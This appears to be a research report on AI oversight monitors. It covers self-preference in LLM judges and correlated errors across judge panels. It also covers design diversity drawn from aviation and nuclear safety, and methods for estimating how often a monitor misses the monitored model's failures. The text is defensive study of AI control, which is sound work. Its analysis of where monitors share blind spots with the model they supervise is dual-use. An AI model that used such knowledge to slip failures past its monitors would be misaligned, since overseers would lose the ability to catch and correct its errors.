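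Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style of models' answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs in which its own answer was wrong and another model's was right. Judges that recognized the wrong answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

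In one experiment, another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognize or favor their own answers, and more likely to choose the correct one. Lower quality probably doesn't explain the improvement, because human raters found the original and altered answers equally good. The edits also affected a judge much more when the altered answer was its own than when it was comparing answers from two other models.

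Mahbub and Feng expected a thorough rewrite to work even better, so they had the judges paraphrase the competitor's answer. Both answers were now in the judge's style, but self-preference increased. Without the difference in style, the judges seem to have relied more on which answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief, and conclude that eliminating it would require separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct.

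They also had models explain the option they had not chosen. Three stronger judges became more willing to accept a competitor's correct option when they had written the explanation themselves. Style therefore had some influence of its own, even when it favored an option the judge had not chosen. But in the replication by Roytburg and colleagues, two of three judges showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers on the same story questions once those were compared with other models' wrong answers. The bias that the synonym swaps targeted may have been fairly small in those judges.

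Rewriting may be more practical for code, where formatting can change without affecting what a program does. Mahbub and Feng restyled programs written by two Llama models and confirmed that they still gave the same test results. The models then recognized their own code less often and judged it more accurately. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own programs over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documentation. When only one program included a written description of what it did, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. After the researchers normalized the code to remove such surface features, no model showed a significant preference for its own programs.

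## Design choices that make a monitor fail differently

When one monitor misses too many failures, the obvious remedy is to add more. If several models each score how suspicious an output looks, averaging the scores cancels part of their errors, but not the part they all share. Suppose the errors in n scores each have variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

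σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent scores,

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which statisticians call the effective sample size. Nine monitors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because with a positive correlation n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Reducing the correlation to 0.25 would make the same nine monitors worth 3.

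### What the effective number leaves out

The formula measures how precise an average score is. A developer also needs to know how often every monitor misses the same failure. Pairwise correlations do not determine this rate, as Chen's mathematics results showed. Suppose nine monitors each miss 20% of failures, and their misses have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. All nine might reach the same verdict on a random half of the failures, missing 20% of that half, and err independently on the other half. About 10% of failures would then get past all nine. Alternatively, a third of the failures might be hard, with each monitor independently missing 60% of those and none of the rest. Only 0.6⁹/3, or about 0.3%, of failures would then get past all nine.

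The individual miss rates and the correlation are the same in both cases, yet joint misses are 30 times as common in one as in the other. Treating the panel as 1.8 independent monitors would give a joint miss rate of 0.2^1.8, or 5.5%, which is wrong in both cases.

Researchers also have to calculate the correlation separately for faulty and correct outputs, because combining them mixes misses with false alarms. Two monitors may raise many of the same false alarms but miss different failures, or the reverse.

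### Panels of model judges

Measured correlations between model judges' errors are high enough that large panels add little over small ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

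On the main dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two more language datasets and a test of preferences between answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A developer without an answer key would not know which judge to pick, so the panel still protects against choosing a bad one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. For example, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the score on the main dataset to only 72.2%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%.

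Kohli measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and attributes only 6.8% of this shortfall to shared difficulty. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. But an item can be easy for people and hard for every model, so measuring difficulty this way may understate its effect.

Larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes on tasks from the same collection. They also showed that this number depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce how people's answers are distributed, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another, the 32 judges did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. The variety of their errors resembled that of four to six people.

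Variety of errors is a poor substitute for accuracy. Li and colleagues constructed a four-judge example in which changing the votes increased the variety of errors by 14% but also raised the panel's error by 25%. After the change, the judges' errors canceled less when averaged.

*RoPoLL* and *SLMJury* both suggest that adding judges to a panel brings limited gains. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of 2.0 to 1.4 independent judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best individual judge. Letting the judges debate was no better, and no debate beat its strongest participant. A judge that had been right could change its verdict after seeing a confident wrong one, which is a reason to collect verdicts before monitors see each other's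 reasoning.

Sometimes a model in the panel gives the right answer but is outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which model to believe.

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 21 judges outperformed all its members at checking whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as the color silver. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Its vote agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, but experts reviewed only the labels that the panel disputed, so the panel counted as right on the other 89% of items. An expert who audited 400 of those items overturned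 3% of their labels.

### Changing the prompt, the model or its training

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to make a monitor different, but it has the weakest evidence of working. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the sampling more random, and the panel remained worth 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, using different prompting strategies also added little to the benefit of voting.

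Changing the model reduces the correlation between judges' errors more than changing the prompt does. The study by Scarinci and colleagues created 21 judges by giving seven models three prompts each. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 when the same model used different prompts and 0.34 when the models differed. A panel of three models with one prompt was 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Based on these correlations, seven models with one prompt each would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges. Using all three prompts would triple the number of calls but add the equivalent of only about 0.3 independent judges.

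Choosing a monitor from a different developer does not guarantee that it will fail differently. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

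Developers can do better by measuring how much judges' errors overlap than by relying on the judges' names. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels' errors were 25% to 56% more varied, but their accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.1 points higher. Finding the right replacements required items with known answers.

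Using a different kind of model may offer little protection against some errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster decision model. On 83 items where Jev had been confidently wrong, the median verdict of three strong language models matched Jev's answer 82 times. Checking for disagreement between them would therefore have exposed almost none of these errors. These are extreme cases, chosen because Jev was confident, and some of the reference labels may be wrong, so the result does not mean that the judges share nearly all their errors.

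The evidence for changing the training data is less direct. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues, which did not involve monitors, changing the data added little to the effect of a separate pretraining run. Kohli leaves open whether specialist training or a different architecture could lower the correlation. A monitor trained on current security reports could catch a bug missing from older training text, but that benefit comes from knowing more about the bug, and the monitored model could be trained on the same reports.

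### Forced diversity in aircraft and nuclear plants

Engineers who build protection systems choose what to vary according to the causes of failure they fear. The Boeing 777's primary flight computers run one program on three kinds of processor. This protects against a design fault in one processor, but a fault in the program would affect all three. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, made by different manufacturers with different processors and software. This guards against more causes of failure but costs more.

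Aircraft designers can also give identical software different inputs, for example from sensors at different points on the airframe. This works if a fault appears only for a few exact input values, because a slightly different reading may avoid them. Rewording a monitor's prompt is a similar idea, but it helps little. Kohli's results suggest that this is because a model that misunderstands a task will usually misunderstand it however the question is phrased.

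Nuclear protection systems go further by measuring different physical quantities. A reactor may shut down because of rising neutron flux or abnormal coolant pressure, so an error in measuring or processing one signal need not hide an accident. For digital systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats software design errors as a credible cause of common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several channels together. Applicants must analyze what would happen if such a failure coincided with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

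A developer could apply this procedure to an AI monitor without estimating any correlation. For each serious failure, such as deleting customer records, the developer assumes that the agent makes the mistake and the monitor misses it, then asks what else would stop the harm. If the only other safeguard is another language model reading the same request, the system has no clearly different protection. A rule that blocks deletions unless a recent backup exists would add such protection, because it does not depend on interpreting the request.

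Joint failures of well-designed protection systems are too rare to measure directly, so designers argue from the causes of failure. This is a sound reason to look for differences in evidence and method between a monitor and the system it supervises, but it does not show how many failures those differences will catch.

### Giving monitors different evidence

Two monitors that read the same misleading document can fail together even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that monitors reading the same record tended to be wrong together, and recommends counting approvals by distinct source. Approvals from three monitors that read an agent's summary of its tests would then count as one, and approval from a fourth that read the test log itself would count as a second.

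A monitor's sources of evidence need separate origins. An error in a customer database, for example, will also appear in a report generated from it. If an agent misreads a request and then writes tests, those tests may confirm the misreading, and a log of them adds no evidence about what the user wanted. The user's original message or an example of the desired result would provide that evidence.

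New evidence can also help a monitor built on the same model as the agent, as source files and tools did in the VeriHarness experiments. But the evidence has to be relevant to the failure. A monitor can learn from current documentation that a library function has changed, but not that the agent applied the right function to the wrong file.

### Checking by another method

Voting and self-checks fail in different ways, even when people write both. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) compared them in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, using programs from the launch interceptor experiment. Twenty-four programmers wrote self-checks, which are code that tests whether a program's results or intermediate values make sense. They first worked from the specification alone, then added checks after reading an existing program.

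The self-checks found faults that a vote among 28 versions had not revealed across a million inputs, probably because a check can examine the program's intermediate values, whereas a vote compares only final answers. An impossible intermediate value can reveal a fault even when all the final answers agree.

However, the programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks were in the wrong place to catch an error, and many raised false alarms. Checks based on the specification alone worked less well than those checks combined with ones based on the code. A different method can therefore catch shared errors, but only if someone thinks of the right check.

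Timothy Shimeall's dissertation, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, extended the comparison to voting, self-checks, testing, code reading and automated data-flow analysis, all applied to independently written versions of the same program. Shimeall and Leveson later concluded that no combination of these techniques made any of the others redundant.

Running tests, where possible, is probably the most useful change of method for an AI monitor. The result depends on what a patch does, so a plausible explanation cannot influence it. The tests may still omit the case that fails or encode the same misunderstanding as the patch. Fixed rules are narrower because they miss harmful actions that nobody listed, but a rule against sending files to unknown servers catches every violation it can detect, however reasonable the agent's justification.

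A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee that a program has a precisely stated property. A proof checker accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones, so it doesn't accept invalid arguments that sound convincing, as language models tend to. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If a model derived the specification from a faulty program, the specification may contain the same fault.

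Probes may detect an error that does not show in a model's written answer. But a probe of the monitored model relies on that model's own information, so it may find nothing unusual if the model has learned something false. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, adding a probe on a second model helped detect repeated errors, mostly when the second model was more capable.

People can also make different mistakes from models. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels and found that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people because the most common human answer was defined as correct, so no item could mislead everyone. People also need time and attention to catch what models miss. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, reviewers stopped few of the dangerous commands that the classifier had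 missed.

### Using another model's surprise

A second model can act as a monitor without giving a verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured the second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, which is higher when the second model gives the answer a lower probability. High perplexity suggests an error. For example, if a model answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, a second model reads the question and answer and gives "1942" a low probability. The second model doesn't have to write its own answer, so the method takes little enough compute to run on every output.

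On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. It did best where the answering model was confidently wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers by OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than chance.

Part of that result may come from Qwen being the stronger model, since it answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo answered 56%. But across model pairs on MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation (0.11) between the capability gap and how well the signal worked. They interpret this as a sign that different architectures matter more than greater capability. With only about 15 pairs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

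The advantage was less consistent on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers. When Llama-3-8B answered with a supporting passage, its own perplexity scored 0.89 and Qwen's scored 0.77. A related signal, the second model's general uncertainty while reading the answer, did better there for some pairs. On school mathematics, where answers included several steps of reasoning, the cross-model signals generally scored between 0.65 and 0.70.

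The method detects disagreement between the two models, so it misses errors to which both assign high probability. The second model's perplexity on the first model's answer is likely to be low when they share a misconception, and high when a correct answer is merely unusual. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked better, but cost 10 to 100 times as much.

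### Strength against difference

A developer choosing a single monitor may have to give up some general skill to get one whose errors differ from the monitored model's. Suppose a strong monitor resembles the monitored model and misses 5% of failures in a general test but 40% of that model's failures. A weaker, less similar monitor misses 20% of both. The strong monitor does better on the general test, but the weaker one is the better choice here because it misses half as many of the monitored model's failures.

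Using both is better still. If either monitor can block an output, a failure gets through only when both miss it. If their misses are independent given a failure, that happens with probability

0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08,

or 8% of the failures. With correlation ρ between their misses, the probability becomes

0.08 + ρ√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08 + 0.196ρ.

At a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses about 14%. In the worst case, the strong monitor misses everything the weaker one misses, and the pair misses 20%, the same as the weaker monitor alone. Negative covariance could bring the rate below 8%, but only if each monitor were especially good at catching what the other missed.

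This example assumes a large gap between the strong monitor's general and conditional miss rates. Without that gap, the stronger monitor is usually the better choice. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) compared 24 monitors from nine model lineages and found that skill mattered more than lineage, and that weak monitors often disagreed because each was wrong in different places. Uncorrelated errors alone don't make a monitor useful, since a monitor that flags outputs at random would have them too.

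An experiment by Goel and colleagues provides evidence that a supervisor's difference from the model it supervises has value beyond the supervisor's strength. They trained larger models on smaller models' labels, which often makes the larger model more accurate than its supervisor, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. They tested whether the larger model gains more when its supervisor makes different mistakes from its own.

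Across the 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and their supervisors averaged 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average to 82.5%. Students tended to gain more when they were less similar to their supervisors, as measured by CAPA, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

Much of the link between supervisor-student similarity and the student's gains reflects the gap in accuracy. When a supervisor is much better at a task than the student, the two necessarily give different answers and the student has more to learn. After controlling for the accuracy gap, Goel and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gains. Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% before the adjustment. This correlation doesn't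 establish that lower similarity causes larger gains.

Their breakdown of the answers includes questions that the weaker supervisor got right but a stronger student trained on the true labels got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels instead answered 42.2% of these correctly. The student trained on the true labels reached 86.3% overall, but combining its knowledge with the supervisor's would have given 89.2%. A weaker monitor may likewise recognize failures that a stronger one misses, although learning from labels and judging an output are different tasks.

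### The cost in false alarms

Adding a monitor that can block outputs also adds its false alarms. Suppose the monitored model in the example completes 10,000 tasks and fails on 200. The strong monitor wrongly flags 2% of good outputs and the weaker one 8%. If the two monitors' misses are independent given a failure, and their false alarms are independent given a good output, the results are as follows.

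| Monitoring rule | Undetected failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, similar monitor alone | 80 | 196 |
| Weaker, different monitor alone | 40 | 784 |
| Block if either flags | 16 | 964 |
| Block only if both flag | 104 | 16 |

Adding the strong monitor to the weaker one catches 24 more failures but raises 180 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra failure caught. If the monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.3, it catches only about 12 more, and the ratio doubles to about 15. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented, since fifteen unnecessary reviews may be justified to prevent one deleted database but not one misspelled comment.

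Raising an alarm only when two monitors both flag an output almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets more failures through than either monitor does alone. A developer who adds a second monitor in this way to reduce interruptions can therefore make the system less safe while appearing to check more thoroughly.

Sending every disagreement among judges to a person can create a lot of review work. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items and were unanimous on the other 319. Reviewing all 681 would have caught about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors, but about 430 of the reviewed answers would have been correct already. The other 29 errors would have gone unnoticed because all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. On 22 further items, all nine were wrong but disagreed, so comparing their answers would have flagged items that no judge got right.

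Comparisons between monitors should also account for how often each one raises an alarm. The pair in the table flags 9.8% of good outputs, so it should be compared with the strong monitor alone, with its threshold lowered until it flags the same share. If the strong monitor then misses only 5% of this model's failures, the developer does not need the second monitor. But lowering the threshold helps only if the strong monitor scored the missed failures as at least a little suspicious. When a monitor shares the misconception behind a failure, it may score the faulty output as safer than much of the correct work, and it would then have to flag all of that correct work before it caught the error.

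## Estimating how often monitor and model fail together

When a monitor misses a model's failure, the log shows an ordinary success. A developer who counts failures from the log will therefore leave out the cases where both the model and the monitor failed.

Suppose a monitor flags 280 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers confirm that 84 of these are real failures. If the monitor catches 90% of the model's failures, there were about 93 in total and it missed about 9. If it catches only 40%, there were 210 and it missed 126. The log would be the same in both cases, so studying the flags more closely won't show which is true. Complaints and later repairs reveal some of the missed failures, but only those that somebody noticed.

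### Testing a monitor on the model's own failures

Planted failures make convenient tests because the tester knows the right verdict in advance. But a monitor might catch every planted coding slip, or every failure borrowed from another model, and still miss cases where the agent it supervises misreads a request. Khullar and colleagues found that prepared examples can also make a model that monitors itself look more reliable than it is.

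An on-policy test avoids these problems by using failures that the monitored model actually made. The tester collects the model's outputs on tasks drawn from normal use, with the same instructions and tools, and runs the monitor on them as it would run in deployment. Someone then identifies the failures without relying on either model, for example through human-written tests, expert review or the eventual real-world result. The conditional miss rate is the share of these failures that the monitor missed.

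If the grader used to identify failures shares the monitor's blind spots, it will overlook failures that the monitor also missed, and the measured miss rate will be too low. Suppose a model fails 200 times and the monitor misses 40 of those failures, or 20%. A third language model grades the outputs and identifies 152 of the 160 failures the monitor caught, but only 20 of the 40 the monitor missed. The measured miss rate is then 20 out of 172, or 12%.

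When failures are rare, a grader that wrongly marks good outputs as failures can distort the estimated miss rate even more. Suppose those 200 failures occurred in 10,000 outputs, and the grader wrongly marks 1% of the 9,800 good outputs, or 98, as failures. A monitor that missed 40 of the real failures and rightly passed all 98 good outputs would appear to have missed 138 of 298 failures, or 46% instead of 20%. Testers should therefore re-examine apparent misses before counting them.

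Checking every output takes a lot of work, but a developer can check a sample. Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 140 of these are failures. They also check a random tenth of the 9,700 outputs it passed and find 6 failures, which implies about 60 in all. The estimated conditional miss rate is 60 / (140 + 60) = 30%, based on 1,270 reviews. This estimate is rough, because finding six failures is compatible with miss rates from about 14% to 48%. Reviewers could check more of the outputs that the monitor scored as slightly suspicious, if they correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. They would still need to check some that it scored as safe, because these may include failures caused by a misconception the monitor shares with the model.

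*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach to estimating a model's failure rate. It combines a small set of outputs labeled by experts with a much larger set labeled only by a model judge. If θ is the failure rate, t the share of failures the judge flags and f the share of good outputs it flags, then

share of outputs flagged = θt + (1 − θ)f.

The small expert-labeled set provides information about t and f, which can be used to estimate θ from the flags. Because the experts label the target model's own outputs, 1 − t is also the judge's conditional miss rate for that model. Estimating t from planted failures could make the estimate of θ wrong as well.

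When failures are very rare, even a large random sample may contain none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples a model under conditions that make failures more common, then labels a single batch of 1,024 outputs. One of its estimators uses importance sampling, which weights each failure by

P(output in normal use) / P(output under amplification).

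A failure that is 100 times as likely under amplification counts for one-hundredth as much in the estimate. The method works well when the amplified sample contains the kinds of failure that occur in normal use. When it contains few of them, the estimate can fall far below the true rate, or far above it if one rare failure appears once and receives a huge weight. A developer could extend the method to joint failures by counting only the failures that the monitor misses, but amplification may not produce those kinds of failure.

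### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor misses a share c of the model's failures, the chance that it catches all of n failures is (1 − c)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that such a result leaves plausible, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives c ≈ 3/n.

If the monitor misses none of 60 real failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the conditional miss rate is below about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failures with no misses. If the monitor misses 6 of 60, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%.

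The calculation assumes that the failures are sampled independently from normal use. Sixty failures caused by the same misread instruction provide little more evidence than one.

If the model fails on 2% of tasks, testers have to check whether about 3,000 outputs are correct to find 60 failures. Suppose the monitor catches all 60. The upper limit on its miss rate is then 3/60, or 5%, and multiplying this by the 2% failure rate gives an undetected failure rate of at most about 0.1%. Finding no joint failures in 3,000 outputs gives the same limit directly, since 3/3,000 is also 0.1%. Measuring the two rates separately therefore saves no work unless testers can find failures with less work than checking outputs at random.

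By the same rule, it takes about 300,000 trials without a joint failure to show directly that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each output, the checking would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Tests on this scale are more practical when a computer can check the results. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 trials without a failure. They report that engineers completed such a test for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

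Changing the software can invalidate the result. Littlewood and colleagues describe a cautious policy of treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only its record since the repair. Updating an AI model or its monitor could change which failures occur or which ones the monitor misses. A developer who updates a model every few months may have to discard much of the evidence from a large test before it is finished, or argue that the update left the joint failure rate unchanged.

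### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some safety-critical systems have requirements far beyond anything a test can confirm. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what a long run without failures says about the future. For an observer with no earlier evidence about a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing, they calculated that

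P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one year without failure, a system has an even chance of running another year without failure but only a 9% chance of running ten more. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer can claim more only by starting with strong reasons to trust the system.

Using two diverse programs gives an observer reason to trust the system only if the observer knows how strongly the programs' failures depend on each other. Measuring that dependence directly runs into the same problem as testing the whole system, because joint failures are as rare as the system failures they cause.

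Experience with earlier systems helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful pairings of model and monitor, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails, even if all the pairings were alike.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much a reliability estimate can depend on assuming that failures are independent. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs, which is a chance of roughly 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero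 to about 1 in 100.

They also describe a test that would probably mislead engineers. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. There is a 92% chance that 100 years of testing would show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the programs are independent would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. An experiment can reveal dependence if joint failures are common enough to observe, but seeing none does not rule out dependence at lower rates.

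Computers have since made much larger tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and that when simulation makes it easy to run many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test can recognize a wrong answer. This doubt is serious for AI monitors. A developer could run a coding agent and its monitor on a million tasks and check the patches with automated tests, but those tests would count any error they don't cover as a success, however many tasks the developer ran.

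Many uses of AI don't need such reliability. A joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for routine patches, and a developer can test for it. But a developer would want a lower rate for actions such as deleting a hospital's records, and testing cannot confirm a rate that low.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many failures two checkers have both missed. Biologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people have inspected a document or program, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

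Suppose one checker finds 40 failures and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first checker found 20 of the second's 30, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all failures, its 40 are two-thirds of the total, so there are 60. In general,

estimated total = n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers the two checkers found and m is the number they both found. Here 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The checkers found 50 different failures between them, which leaves 10 that neither found.

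The argument assumes that the first checker is as likely to find a failure the second checker found as any other failure. Suppose there are 100 failures, and 40 of them come from a misconception that both checkers share, so neither can find them. The first checker finds 40 of the other 60 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimate is again 60 failures in total and 10 unseen, but the correct numbers are 100 and 50. If the first checker is the monitor, its miss rate appears to be 33% but is really 60%. The counts would be the same if the shared misconception had caused 4,000 failures instead of 40.

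Less extreme dependence has a similar effect. If the checkers find shares p₁ and p₂ of all N failures, and the covariance between their finds is C, the expected overlap is N(p₁p₂ + C). For large counts, the estimate is therefore about

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + C).

A positive covariance between two checkers' finds makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high. Two checkers that specialize in different kinds of failure might find none in common, which would make the estimate infinite.

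Studies of software inspections confirm that underestimation is the more common problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that estimates are too low because inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

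More elaborate capture-recapture models allow some faults to be harder to find than others. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, recommended these models for inspections, based on an earlier analysis of professionals reviewing NASA requirements documents. But the estimates were occasionally far too high or too low. A manager has no way of knowing which ones, so the method may be hard to rely on even though it is usually accurate.

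Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture-recapture to a related problem, estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. In simulations where logs lost records one at a time, the method's 95% intervals contained the true count 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the three records could not show. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider, so the result would not have alerted an auditor to the problem.

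The method did better in a live experiment that interrupted the logging software. Its intervals contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded count as failures. To achieve this, the method needed a record of the system's final state as well as two logs of the agent's activity. With the two logs alone, the intervals contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. For monitors, this favors using a second checker that works from different evidence. Two language models reading the same transcript are likely to give a falsely reassuring estimate because they can miss the same failures.

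When the checkers are probably positively correlated, a developer can still use the result as a rough lower estimate of how many failures remain unseen. The true number is probably at least that high, so a low estimate is weak evidence that few remain.

### The beta factor

Engineers often have to estimate joint failures without enough data to measure them. Since the 1970s, many have used the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures assumed to have a cause that disables its partner too. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

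P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If the monitor and the model each fail with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures have a common cause, then common causes make both fail with probability βp = 0.001. Separate failures coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)², or about 0.00008. The monitor and model therefore fail together with a total probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.0001 if their failures were independent.

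Making both components ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures a hundredfold if the components failed independently. With β fixed at 0.1, it would reduce them only about tenfold, because the common-cause term is proportional to p.

This formula describes two components that do the same job and fail equally often. For a monitor, β can instead stand for the share of the monitored model's failures that the monitor misses for a shared reason. If it misses a fraction m of the rest, then

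P(miss | failure) = β + (1 − β)m.

With β at 0.3 and m at 0.1, the monitor misses 37% of failures. If the model fails on 2% of tasks, 74 failures per 10,000 tasks go undetected, compared with 20 if there were no shared causes. Under the formula, the conditional miss rate cannot be lower than β, so an on-policy test with no misses in 60 failures puts an upper limit of about 5% on both.

Industrial engineers commonly set β with a checklist. According to Govardhan Rao and colleagues, the method in the international safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions in eight groups, and an engineer's answers determine β. A checklist for AI monitors could ask whether the monitor and the model it supervises share a base model, instructions, evidence or feedback data. Its scores would mean little until researchers had compared them with measured conditional miss rates for many pairs of models.

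*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes values of β for AI systems that audit other AI systems. For each value, the table adds the probability that the two systems fail together if each fails 1% of the time.

| What the auditor and the audited system share | β | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and tools | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| Tools or hosting, but different versions of the model | 0.70 | 0.0070 |
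| At most a cloud host, with models from different families and companies | 0.46 | 0.0046 |
| No learned component | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

Only the value of 0.46 is based on measurements of AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived it from Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, assuming that each judge is wrong 10% of the time. They chose 0.90 and 0.70 themselves, and took 0.05 from the top of the range expected under IEC 61508 for diverse industrial electronics, which is roughly 0.005 to 0.05.

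Even 0.46 is uncertain, because the calculation assumes that all the correlation comes from causes that make every judge fail at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the same correlation is compatible with much lower values, and that the judges were not auditing anything. The 0.05 figure is also optimistic if the person who wrote a fixed rule misunderstood the task in the same way as the person who configured the agent.

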